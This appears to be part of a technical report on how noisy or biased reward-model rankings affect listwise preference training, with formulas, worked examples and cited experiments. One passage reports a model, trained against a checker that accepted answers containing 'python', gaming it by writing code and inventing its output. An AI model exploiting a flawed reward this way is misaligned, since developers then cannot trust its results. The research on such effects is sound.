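Disagreement was small for most pairs and large for a few. It also helped to find errors, which Formenti and colleagues defined as pairs where the ensemble's average verdict differed from that of a larger language model. The ensemble agreed with the larger model on 92.0% of pairs in the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4% in the highest-variance tenth. But the highest-variance tenth contained only about 17% of all the errors, so rechecking only those pairs would miss most of them.

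A simpler signal, how close the average probability is to 50%, was better than variance at finding wrong verdicts. Among the tenth of pairs closest to 50%, 47.5% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 40.6% among the tenth with the highest variance. Variance can miss near-ties because if all five members rate a pair at 51%, the variance is zero even though the order is almost a coin toss. It can therefore supplement distance from 50% as a way to find near-ties, but cannot replace it.

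Variance is even less reliable for comparing datasets. Formenti and colleagues also had the ensemble judge pairs of responses from a single small language model. They then trained two copies of that model against each other, one to write responses that increased disagreement within the ensemble and the other to write responses that reduced it.

| Source of the pairs | Mean variance | Share of wrong verdicts |
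|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model, before training | 0.0051 | 34.3% |
| UltraFeedback, responses from different models | 0.0067 | 24.3% |
| Two copies of one model, after training | 0.0139 | 19.4% |

The set with the least disagreement had the most errors, probably because two responses from the same model are often close in quality. All the members then give each response a roughly 50% chance of being the better one, and they are frequently wrong together. Listwise training may have the same problem, since all K responses to a prompt often come from one model.

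The ensemble should not be too small. If the errors are normal, a variance estimated from three members has a standard error as large as the variance itself, and with ten members the standard error is still 47%. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a program that shifted probability toward options with high estimated rewards and was designed to give less weight to uncertain ones. The program ended up worse off than it started 3.4% of the time when it ignored uncertainty and 0.8% when it used the exact variances. The figure was 1.3% with variances estimated from ten members, 2.3% with five, and 5.2% with three, so using estimates from three members was worse than ignoring uncertainty.

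Resampling and retraining measure different errors, which are best reported separately. Resampling measures the random part of a judge's score, which is drawn anew for each response and so tends to average out over a large dataset. Errors that arise by chance during a reward model's training, which retraining measures, stay fixed once developers freeze the model. If that model happens to overrate answers with bullet points, it will do so for every prompt, and a model trained on its rankings can learn the pattern.

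### Accuracy at each score gap

Pairs of responses labelled with human preferences allow a more direct check. For each pair, the auditor records the gap between the two scores and whether people preferred the higher-scoring response. Accuracy should be near 50% for the smallest gaps and rise as the gap grows.

The logistic curve in *WildReward* has the form

$$P(\text{order is right}) = \sigma(a\,d + b),$$

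where d is the score gap, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Its average error of less than 3 points is an expected calibration error, which groups pairs by predicted confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. For ArmoRM, an older reward model, the same measure came to 8.8 points. A gap can therefore be a much better guide to accuracy for one reward model than for another, even after each has had its own curve fitted.

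The constant b is usually unnecessary. When the gap is zero the order is arbitrary, so accuracy must be 50%, which requires b = 0. The slope a then gives the noise in the units of the scores. Because σ(1.7z) is very close to Φ(z), the earlier formula for observed gaps implies

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{R}} \approx \frac{1.2}{a}.$$

For example, if pairs with a gap of 0.5 are in the right order 73% of the time, then a is about 2 and η/√R is about 0.6. The formula depends only on this ratio, so there is no need to estimate η and R separately.

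The plot should show accuracy at each gap, not accuracy for all pairs above a threshold. *WildReward* used thresholds, so its 87% accuracy for the half of pairs with gaps above 0.2 includes pairs with much larger gaps. Overall accuracy on the same benchmark was 77% for the smaller of its two models and 78% for the larger, so accuracy on the other half must have been only about 67 to 70%.

The number of labels limits how finely the plot can group the pairs. With 100 pairs in a group and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. A thousand labels are enough for ten such groups. The logistic curve uses all the labels at once, so its slope is more precise than any single point on the plot, provided the points follow the curve.

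Mistakes in the labels make a reward model look noisier than it is. If people mislabel a share λ of pairs at random, a true accuracy of p appears as

$$\lambda + (1 - 2\lambda)\,p.$$

With λ = 10%, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 82%, and measured accuracy cannot exceed 90% at any gap. An auditor can estimate λ by having two people label the same pairs, then solve for p. This correction treats label errors as equally common at every gap. People probably make more of them on close pairs, in which case the correction will overstate the reward model's noise on near-ties.

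The pairs should also come from the lists that will be used in training. Formenti and colleagues' ensemble was wrong on 24% of pairs with responses from different models and 34% of pairs with responses from a single model. A curve fitted on a public benchmark might not reflect such a difference, because pairs at a given gap may be easier there than in the training lists.

### Scale separation reliability

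Often the available data are a judge's pairwise verdicts, without scores. Education researchers have long worked with such data in comparative judgment, a grading method in which teachers repeatedly decide which of two essays is better. A Bradley-Terry model uses their decisions to estimate each essay's quality and the standard error of that estimate.

The usual measure of how far to trust the result is scale separation reliability (SSR):

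$$\text{SSR} = \frac{V - \text{MSE}}{V}.$$

V is the variance of the estimated qualities, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. The numerator estimates the variance in true quality, so SSR estimates the reliability R. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) write SSR equivalently as G²/(1 + G²), where G is the standard deviation of true quality divided by the square root of MSE.

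Suppose that a judge model has compared four responses many times, with these invented results:

| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated quality | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Standard error | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The estimates have a variance of 1.63. The squared standard errors are 0.25, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.23. SSR is therefore (1.63 − 0.23)/1.63, or 0.86. A reliability of 0.86 implies, by the arccosine formula, that about 12% of pairs are in the wrong order.

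As in the earlier four-response example, most of that reliability comes from D. Without D, the variance falls to 0.28 and the average squared error to 0.19, so SSR is only 0.32 and the expected share of wrong pairs is 31%. An auditor who cares about the order of the good responses should calculate SSR for those responses alone. An SSR calculated from three or four responses is very uncertain, so it makes sense to pool V and MSE over many prompts before dividing.

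In practice, SSR is fairly high. Verhavert and colleagues collected 27 sets of results from real assessments, mostly in schools and universities, with an average of 27 comparisons for each piece of work. SSR averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. The researchers also split the judges in each assessment into two groups, estimated quality from each group separately and correlated the two sets of estimates. SSR was a good indicator of this correlation. The evidence was mixed on whether SSR also measures agreement with true quality, which they approximated with the results from all the judges together.

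SSR can be too high because it subtracts only the error that the standard errors cover. Any other source of spread counts as true variation. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) lists conditions under which earlier research found this:

- An adaptive algorithm chooses which pairs to compare, usually by matching items with similar current estimates. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck then meets mostly strong essays and rarely the weak ones that might expose the mistake, which is one plausible reason for the inflated spread.
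- The judges have different standards, but the model assumes that they all see the same underlying quality.
- The true variance is small, below about 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The evidence for this condition is more tentative.

The Bradley-Terry standard errors are calculated on the assumption that comparisons are independent. When a language model judges the same pair six times, it may repeat the same mistake each time. Counting those verdicts as six independent observations makes the standard errors too small and SSR too high.

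*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* simulated sets of 20 to 100 items to find out how many comparisons are enough. The sets had five levels of true variance, including zero, and the researchers added comparisons one at a time, up to 200 per item. They found that estimating the variance accurately takes many comparisons, although SSR can be useful even while the estimate is still too high. They recommend 41 comparisons per item, more than the 12 to 37 in earlier advice, but say the number depends partly on how many items there are and how much they truly vary.

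For a list of eight responses, 41 comparisons per response means 164 in total, since each comparison involves two responses. There are only 28 distinct pairs, so the judge would have to compare each pair about six times. Because most of those comparisons would be repeats, and eight is well below the smallest set in the simulations, the figure of 41 is only a rough guide here. It does suggest that one verdict per pair, which gives each response only seven comparisons, is far too little to estimate reliability for each list separately.

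### Confidence sets for ranks

SSR describes a whole list, but training uses the order of particular responses within it. To decide which orderings the data support, an auditor can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of responses and count the pair as ordered only if the interval excludes zero.

For A and B in the example, the estimated difference is 0.8. If their errors are independent, its standard error is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or 0.64, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.1. It includes zero, so the data do not settle whether A is better than B. The same is true of A and C and of B and C. All three intervals for D exclude zero. (Bradley-Terry estimates for one list are not fully independent, so a real calculation should take the standard error of each difference from the fitted model.)

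These results give each response a range of possible ranks. Its best possible rank is 1 plus the number of responses that are clearly better, and its worst is K minus the number that are clearly worse. Here A, B and C could each rank anywhere from first to third, and D is fourth. The stored order A, B, C, D implies six pairwise comparisons, and the data support three of them.

Checking more pairs makes at least one false result more likely. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of pairs. This widens the intervals enough that, at least 95% of the time, every true rank in the list falls inside its set. With six pairs, each interval extends 2.64 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. In the example, D still ranks last, though only narrowly when compared with C.

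The test is strict when each response has a single score, because the 95% interval for a pair then excludes zero only if the two scores differ by more than 2.8η. For a reward model with R = 0.8, the table shows how many randomly chosen pairs from lists of eight would pass. The second row assumes all the noise comes from resampling, so averaging can reduce it.

| Scores per response | Ordered, each pair tested alone | Ordered, corrected for 28 pairs |
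|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 16% |
| 8 | 73% | 59% |

At this reliability, about 85% of pairs are in the right order even with one score per response. Many pairs that fail the test are therefore ordered correctly, and failing it is not evidence that two responses are equally good. A developer who discarded every failing pair would lose much valid information along with the errors.

### Biases that every score shares

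Repeated scoring and ensembles can only detect errors that vary. If every run or every model makes the same mistake, the results agree and the measured noise is low.

More scores can make the audit worse when the judge is biased. Suppose that two answers are equally good but a judge adds 0.5 points to the longer one, and that η is also 0.5. With one score each, the interval for the difference extends 1.4 points on either side of the estimate and will usually include zero. With 16 scores each, it extends only 0.35 points and will usually exclude zero. The audit would then wrongly report that the longer answer is better, because repeated scoring narrows the interval without removing the judge's bias.

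The five models of Formenti and colleagues individually agreed with the labels on 74.1% to 75.2% of pairs, and averaging them raised agreement only to 75.7%. If five models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, so these models must have shared nearly all of their errors. Bias is one possible cause, but so are mistakes in the labels, which count against every model equally, and pairs that are truly close, which are hard for all of them.

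The pairs on which an ensemble agrees are a good place to look for bias, since random error should be rare there. Even in the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance, the five models were wrong 8% of the time. An auditor can have people label a sample of such pairs, then compare the error rate when the longer response scored higher with the rate when the shorter one did. A large difference suggests a length bias that rescoring would not reveal. People should do the labeling because another language model may also be biased toward long answers. A language model produced the labels behind the 8% figure, so that figure leaves out errors from any bias it shared with the five models.

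## What a wrong order does in the Plackett-Luce loss

The Plackett-Luce loss uses only the stored order, so a scoring error has no effect unless it changes that order. An error that does so changes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a response's implicit reward s rises. Training raises s when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

### The gradient at each position

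In the series of choices that makes up a ranking, the response at position m is in the pool of remaining responses for the first m choices and wins the last of them. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{PL}}}{\partial s_{\tau(m)}} = -1 + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\exp(s_{\tau(m)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(s_{\tau(j)})}.$$

The −1 comes from the step that picks the response. Each fraction is the probability of picking the response next from one pool, given by a softmax over the pool's current implicit rewards.

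At the start of training every s is zero, so a response's share is one divided by the size of the pool. With K = 4, the gradients are:

| Position | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 1/4 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −1 + 1/4 + 1/3 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −1 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 | +0.08 |
| 4 | −1 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 | +1.08 |

The gradients sum to zero because, as Rafailov and colleagues proved, adding the same amount to every reward in a list leaves the probability of each ranking unchanged. The loss pushes hardest on the last response, lowering its reward, and barely changes the third. The gradients are more uneven in longer lists. With K = 8, the first response has a gradient of −0.88 and the last has +1.72.

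### Swapping two neighbours

Suppose that response u belongs at position k and response v just below it, but noise swaps them. Let T be the sum of exp(s) over all the responses below both. Both u and v are in the pool for the first k choices whichever comes first, and neither is in it after choice k + 1. The swap therefore changes only the pool for choice k + 1, which should contain v and the responses below but now contains u and the responses below. The loss changes by

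$$L_{\text{swapped}} - L_{\text{correct}} = \log\left(e^{s_u}+T\right) - \log\left(e^{s_v}+T\right).$$

Differentiating this shows that the swap raises the gradient on u by $e^{s_u}/(e^{s_u}+T)$ and lowers the gradient on v by $e^{s_v}/(e^{s_v}+T)$. Each change equals the response's softmax share among itself and the responses ranked below the pair. When all scores are equal, this share is 1/(K − k).

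| Swapped positions, K = 4 | Change in each gradient at equal scores |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 |

At the start of training, a swap at the bottom of the list has three times the effect of one at the top, and with K = 8 it has seven times the effect. Few developers would choose this weighting, since the order of the two worst responses usually matters least. The harm depends on how often the bottom pair is a near-tie. If most prompts have a long tail of poor responses, like the four that Aouad and colleagues examined, the near-ties are mainly among the good responses, where a swap has the smallest initial effect.

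That effect can grow during training. Swapping the last two responses always changes their gradients by 1, because no responses rank below them and so T is zero. Higher in the list, the change approaches 1 as the implicit rewards of the responses below fall relative to the swapped pair and T shrinks. If the top two of four responses have equal implicit rewards and the other two are each 3 units lower, swapping the top two changes their gradients by 0.91, compared with 0.33 at the start. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, 3 units of implicit reward is a difference of 30 in the log-ratio, or 0.1 per token for a 300-token response.

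A third good response limits this growth. In the earlier example, where A, B and C are nearly equal and D is much worse, swapping A and B changes their gradients by at most about 1/2 as long as C's score stays close to theirs. The change from swapping B and C approaches 1 as D's score falls further below theirs.

Moving a response several places has a larger effect. If an error promotes the last of four responses to first place, that response's gradient goes from +1.08 to −0.75, a change of 1.83. This equals the sum of the changes from the three neighbour swaps that would move it there. Random noise seldom causes such an error when the worst response is clearly worse. In the example, D outscores A in only 0.2% of lists.

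A longer list contains more near-ties, but swapping the items in one has less effect on average, at least early in training. At equal scores, the average neighbour swap changes each gradient by 0.61 with K = 4 and 0.37 with K = 8.

### A pairwise loss for comparison

A developer can also split the ranking into pairs and add up the logistic losses $-\log\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. Rafailov and colleagues made six pairs from each set of four completions in an experiment on film-review sentiment. Under this loss, swapping two neighbours affects only the term for their own pair, and the loss changes by

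$$-\log\sigma(s_v - s_u) + \log\sigma(s_u - s_v) = s_u - s_v.$$

Under the pairwise loss, the gradient on u therefore rises by exactly 1 and the gradient on v falls by exactly 1, at any position and at any stage of training. The learning rate can rescale either loss, so the absolute sizes of the changes are not comparable, but their pattern across positions is. The pairwise loss gives every neighbour swap the same weight, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss gives less weight to a swap when strong responses remain below it.

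### Do random errors cancel out?

Random errors partly cancel. In the four-response example with noise η = 0.5, averaging the initial gradients over all the orders that noise can produce gives these values, treating D as always last:

| Response | Gradient from the correct order | Average gradient with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | −0.43 |
| B | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| C | +0.08 | −0.29 |
| D | +1.08 | +1.08 |

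Noise removes most of the push that separates A from C but leaves the push against D intact, which is reasonable because A, B and C are almost equally good.

Random flips also limit how far apart two responses end up. Suppose that training could redraw the order of a single pair many times, with flip probability p. The pushes would balance when the gap in implicit reward reached

$$s_u - s_v = \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

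For A and B, where p is 44.4%, the gap is about 0.2, but without flips it would keep growing. Random error therefore pulls near-tied responses toward equal scores.

A dataset usually holds only one stored order per prompt, though, so errors can cancel only across prompts, through features that many responses share. Suppose that 10,000 lists each contain a near-tie between a longer and a shorter response, and that each near-tie is ordered at random. The longer response ranks higher about half the time, and the net push toward length has a standard deviation of 1% of the total push. In a batch of 64 lists, the standard deviation is 12.5%. Random errors thus add variance to each update, but most of this variance averages out over a large dataset.

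Experiments in reinforcement learning support this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems and deliberately corrupted the program that checked the answers. Moderate random error slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean baseline at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

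A wrong order does more harm when a model trains on a fixed set of rankings. Egashira and colleagues used new problems at every step, so their models never saw the same wrong reward twice. With a stored ranking, each pass repeats the same error, and the loss on that list keeps falling as the gap grows in the wrong direction. A large model can achieve this by memorising the responses. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on repeated rounds of DPO, warns that incorrect or inconsistent labels can lead to overfitting and weaker alignment. Wu and colleagues address this with a loss that treats the stored ranking as uncertain.

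The DPO gradient makes some wrong labels more influential than correct ones. Each pair has weight $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$, which is large when the implicit rewards contradict the label. If a model has learned from other prompts to give the better response a reward 2 units higher, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one has 0.88. The effect is small for near-ties, because the learned gap stays close to zero and either label has a weight of about one half. The most influential errors are therefore reversals of clearly different responses.

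Random errors can still be harmful when they affect clear pairs. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SimPO, a pairwise method that needs no reference model. The model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.1%, compared with 32.1% when trained on the original labels. The clean run made only one pass over the data, so if the noisy run did too, memorisation through repetition is unlikely to explain the drop. The flips affected clear and close pairs equally, so the same number of errors confined to near-ties would probably do less harm.

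### Errors that repeat

Errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to the responses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, calls an error systematic if a feature of the response, such as a particular word or layout, triggers it. A model can learn to produce that feature, but it cannot learn to trigger a random error.

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors in the same arithmetic experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance plateaued below the level reached with clean training. When the word was "python", performance collapsed to almost zero because the model began writing code and inventing its output. Rejecting correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, since the model could switch to another format. A wrong order in a ranking always overrates one response while underrating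 another, so ranked data cannot contain only the milder error of underrating.

The overall error rate did not predict the damage. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results. An audit that measures only the share of wrong orders could therefore make a harmful reward model look better than a harmless one.

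A similar difference appears in preference training. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels according to length, so that shorter responses were marked as better. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels this way, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

A bias toward longer responses does little direct harm when two responses are nearly tied in quality. But if the model learns from thousands of near-ties that length is valuable, it will write long answers where short ones would be better.

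### What decides close pairs

Recent studies suggest that length often decides close pairs. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and could call a tie. Twelve language models judged the same pairs. When the person called a tie in overall quality but the model chose a winner, the model chose the longer response 69.5% of the time on average. Only one person labelled each pair, and some of the longer responses may have been slightly better.

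On 8.9% of comparisons, the best five judges in that study all agreed on a verdict that differed from the person's. In 57% of these shared errors, the judges picked a winner where the person saw a tie.

The preference for length also appears in full rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models that evaluate medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. This estimate compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and accounts for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared. It does not show how much of the extra length was useful content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by padding some answers with filler and cutting content from others. All five judges could recognise the more complete answer, and a Claude model mildly penalised filler. Part of the usual preference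 for longer answers is therefore a preference for completeness.

Other results show little or no length bias. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 chose the longer response in 49.4% of RewardBench pairs with clearly different lengths, and the longer response was better in 49.9%. Each of those pairs has a known better answer, so the result does not show what the model does when neither response is better. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model gave its highest score to the longest of five responses for 30.8% of prompts. The researchers concluded that length was not the dominant factor, but the figure is well above the 20% expected by chance.

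The strongest evidence against a length bias in near-ties comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*. They took 847 groups of eight medical answers, where all the answers in a group had received the same reward, split each group into four pairs, and had a model judge each pair in both orders. They kept a preference only if the two verdicts agreed. This left 120 of roughly 3,400 pairs, and the longer response won 60 of them. The judge was instructed to focus on medical correctness, which may have reduced any length bias. The result suggests that length matters less when a judge can leave close pairs undecided, which a strict ranking doesn't allow.

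A response's position in the prompt also commonly influences a model's judgment. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that this bias is strongest when responses are close in quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges were right on 47–51% of the pairs where swapping the responses changed the verdict, compared with 60–69% of the other pairs. The bias can also consistently favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of the 795 comparisons where it picked the same position in both orders.

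A model in training cannot learn position bias directly, because position is not a property of the response. But if the developer does not randomise the order and responses from one source always come second, the bias favours that source, and the trained model can learn its style. Style can be an easy cue. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) paired responses from different models and found that a simple classifier could often identify the preferred response from formatting such as bold text and headings. In one set of pairs, it did so perfectly.

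If a repeated bias makes the longer response win 69.5% of the 10,000 near-ties, the net push toward length is 39% of the total, compared with about 1% from chance. By the formula for balanced pushes, the gap in implicit reward would settle at 0.82 in favour of the longer response. With β = 0.1, training would raise the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by a factor of about 3,800. Spread over 300 tokens, this is a shift of less than 3% per token, so the model's writing might not change noticeably.

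Trained models pick up such preferences. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labelled the same responses in two ways, by GPT-4o's preferences and by a rule that favoured the larger model's response. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average than the model trained on the rule's labels.

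## What a wrong order does in losses weighted by rank

Unlike the Plackett-Luce loss, lambda losses weight each pair by how much its order matters to a measure of ranking quality. Some lambda losses amplify errors in near-ties because their weights emphasise the top of the list, where good responses can be hard to separate. Whether a lambda loss does this depends mostly on how the developer makes the labels.

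### Measuring the quality of a ranking

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is a measure from search engine research. It adds up the value of every item in a ranking and counts items near the top more heavily:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+p_i)}.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of item i, which is higher for better items, and $p_i$ is the item's position in the ranking. The numerator is the gain, written $G_i$. The logarithm in the denominator scales the gain by a discount of 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.43 for fourth. The normalised version, NDCG, divides the result by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

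The four responses have true qualities A = 2.0, B = 1.9, C = 1.8 and D = 0.0, with noise η = 0.5. If the noise is normal, the average win probabilities that Liu and colleagues use as labels are about 0.67, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.13, counting each response's comparison with itself as one half. Swapping A and B lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.986, while swapping A and D lowers it to 0.77.

### LambdaRank

NDCG is hard to train on directly because its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. It depends on a model's scores only through the order they produce, so a small change in a score usually has no effect, and a change that reorders the list makes NDCG jump. Burges, Ragno and Le avoided this problem in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006) by sorting the items first and then specifying directly how hard to push each one up or down. They tried ten rules on web search data and kept the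 best, which multiplies the gradient of the ordinary pairwise logistic loss by the change in NDCG from swapping the two items. They called the method LambdaRank.

In *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, Burges (2010) explains why weighting all pairs equally can be a poor choice for search. In one example, a relevant result falls three places from the top while another, further down, rises five. The number of wrongly ordered pairs drops from 13 to 11, but a user who reads only the first few results is worse off.

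Burges assumes that the correct ranking is "deterministically known" and uses only pairs with different labels. Human graders in web search typically rated relevance on five levels, so many near-ties received the same label and the loss excluded them. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, so the loss includes most near-ties when those scores are the labels.

LiPO's lambda loss, known as LiPO-λ, is

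$$L_\lambda = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+p_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+p_j)}\right|.$$

The labels determine the gains and which response in a pair should rank higher. The positions come from sorting the implicit rewards s, so they follow the model's current ranking and change during training. The pair's weight is the change in unnormalised DCG from swapping the two responses.

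### Does the weight amplify near-ties?

The effect of a wrong order depends on the labels. When only an order is available, Liu and colleagues treat each response as certain to beat everything ranked below it. The average win probabilities for four responses are then 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, regardless of how much the responses differ in quality. The table shows each pair's weight as a percentage of the weight on A and D, assuming the model currently ranks the responses A, B, C, D.

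| Pair | Win-probability labels | Rank-only labels |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 100% | 100% |
| B and D | 32% | 21% |
| A and C | 16% | 63% |
| C and D | 10% | 3% |
| A and B | 6% | 25% |
| B and C | 2% | 8% |
| Share of total weight on pairs among A, B and C | 15% | 44% |

A loss with equal weights would put 50% of the total weight on the three near-ties. With win-probability labels, the lambda weight reduces this share to 15%, which protects against errors in these pairs. Rank-only labels remove most of that protection. The share is then slightly below 50%, and the pair A and C, which noise reverses in 39% of lists, gets 1.7 times the average weight.

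When a wrong order swaps the labels of A and B, each gets the other's gain, which also affects their pairs with other responses. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes A upward before and after the swap when all implicit rewards are equal. For the lambda losses, the model's ranking stays A, B, C, D.

| Loss | Push on A, correct order | Push on A, A and B swapped | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
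| Pairwise, equal weights | 1.50 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | 44% |
| Lambda, rank-only labels | 0.40 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Lambda, win-probability labels | 0.17 | 0.13 | 24% |

When labels contain only ranks, the lambda loss is about as sensitive to a wrong order as a pairwise loss with equal weights, and more sensitive than the Plackett-Luce loss.

In longer lists, the labels are closer together, so the pair in first and second place gets less weight relative to the pair in first and last place. With eight responses and rank-only labels, it gets about 10% as much. The discount still strongly favours the top of the list, because the difference between its values for first and second place is about 21 times the difference for seventh and eighth. The Plackett-Luce loss has the opposite pattern at the start of training.

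### A related weight that does amplify them

For years LambdaRank had no known loss function, only a rule for its gradients. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, showed that LambdaRank minimises an upper bound on the shortfall in NDCG, with the ranks recomputed from the current scores at each round. They also derived a tighter bound, whose weight keeps the gain difference but replaces the discount difference with a factor that depends only on how many places apart the two items are. The factor is 0.37 for neighbours anywhere in the list, 0.13 for items two places apart and 0.07 for those three places apart.

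This weight is larger for neighbours in the ranking, which are the pairs most likely to be near-ties. In the four-response example, the three near-ties get 16% of the total weight with win-probability labels and 59% with rank-only labels. The rank-only share is above the 50% that equal weights would give, so the common claim is right here.

The tighter bound also overfitted in one of two software implementations. On a large web search dataset, with settings chosen for LambdaRank's tree-based version, it reached an NDCG of 98.7% on the training data, while the tree-based version reached 64.2%. After separate tuning, it scored 50.1% on the test data, slightly below the tree-based version's 50.7%. A mixture of the two methods' weights scored highest, at 51.2%. The overfitting may have come partly from fitting errors in the labels, but flexible models can overfit accurate labels too.

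The names make it easy to choose the wrong weight. Rax's *Ranking Losses*, the reference page for the software library that Liu and colleagues used, uses the name "lambdaloss" for the tighter version. LiPO also calls its loss "lambda-loss", but its formula matches the library's older DCG weight, so an auditor should check the formula in the code.

### Noise in the labels themselves

The pair A and B gets a 6% weight when their labels are as close as their true qualities. If the labels come from single noisy scores, they can be much further apart. Suppose noise adds 0.6 to B's score, putting B ahead of A by 0.5. Converting these scores to win probabilities gives A a label of 0.59 and B a label of 0.77. The weight on the pair more than quadruples, and the push on A falls by 43%. In nearly half of the lists where noise reverses A and B, the reversed gap is at least this large.

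Even so, weighting by the observed gap helps on average, because large gaps are less often wrong. Suppose that the labels are proportional to the scores, and ignore the discount. Each pair then has a weight equal to the size of its observed gap. If the weight counts as positive when the order is right and negative when it is wrong, the total is on average √R times the sum of all the weights, because √R is the correlation between observed and true gaps. The share of weight on wrong orders is therefore

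$$\frac{1-\sqrt{R}}{2}.$$

| Reliability R | Wrong share, equal weights | Wrong share, weighted by observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3% |

At a reliability of 0.8, this weighting cuts the influence of wrong orders by almost two thirds. The formula accounts only for random error. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, the bias widens the label gap and increases the weight.

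A reward model that compares two responses directly may avoid some of this problem. If it is well calibrated, it will give each response about a 50% chance of being better when it cannot distinguish them, however noisy separate scores would be.

### How rescaling can undo the protection

Some developers stretch the labels in each list so that the best response always gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This does little harm in the four-response example, because D keeps the good responses close together on the new scale. The pair A and B would get 6.9% as much weight as the pair A and D, instead of 6.0%.

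Stretching the labels to run from 0 to 1 does harm when the responses in a list are about equally good. Liu and colleagues compare a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The lambda loss gives the best and worst responses in the first list about 50 times as much weight as those in the second. After stretching, both lists have labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, so they get the same weights. A list with almost no information about quality then counts as much as one with clear differences.

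NDCG's normalisation can have a similar effect when the labels are raw scores, because dividing by a small ideal DCG magnifies differences among bad responses. Suppose four poor responses have labels of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Swapping the top two lowers NDCG by 7.8 percentage points. With labels of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which have the same gaps, the same swap lowers it by only 0.3 points. Using average win probabilities as labels avoids this, since they always average 0.5 within a list.

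The range of the labels also matters because the gain is exponential. For labels between 0 and 1, the gain is nearly linear. On a judge's scale from 0 to 10, the difference in gain between scores of 9.0 and 8.9 is 256 times the difference between 1.0 and 0.9. Putting such scores into the formula unchanged would greatly amplify small differences among the best responses.

### Ranks at the first training step

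The discount depends on the model's current ranking, but at the first step every implicit reward is zero, so the ranks depend on how the software breaks ties. In Rax, tied items keep their input order unless the caller supplies a random key, and the function for the DCG weight lists no key argument. The first ranks therefore probably follow the order in which the developer stored the responses.

If the developer stored each list with the best response first, the initial ranks repeat the reward model's order, including its errors. If the stored order is random, the discount is effectively random too. Every pair then has the same average discount difference, so only the gains distinguish one pair from another. On average, the pair A and B would get 9% as much weight as the pair A and D with win-probability labels, or 39% as much with rank-only labels.

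Exact ties mostly disappear after the first update, since the model has changed by the next batch. The ranks then depend on very small differences in implicit reward, so the discount probably means little until the model learns to separate good responses from bad ones. Shuffling each list before training at least prevents the stored order from favouring the responses the labels favour.

### The LiPO experiments

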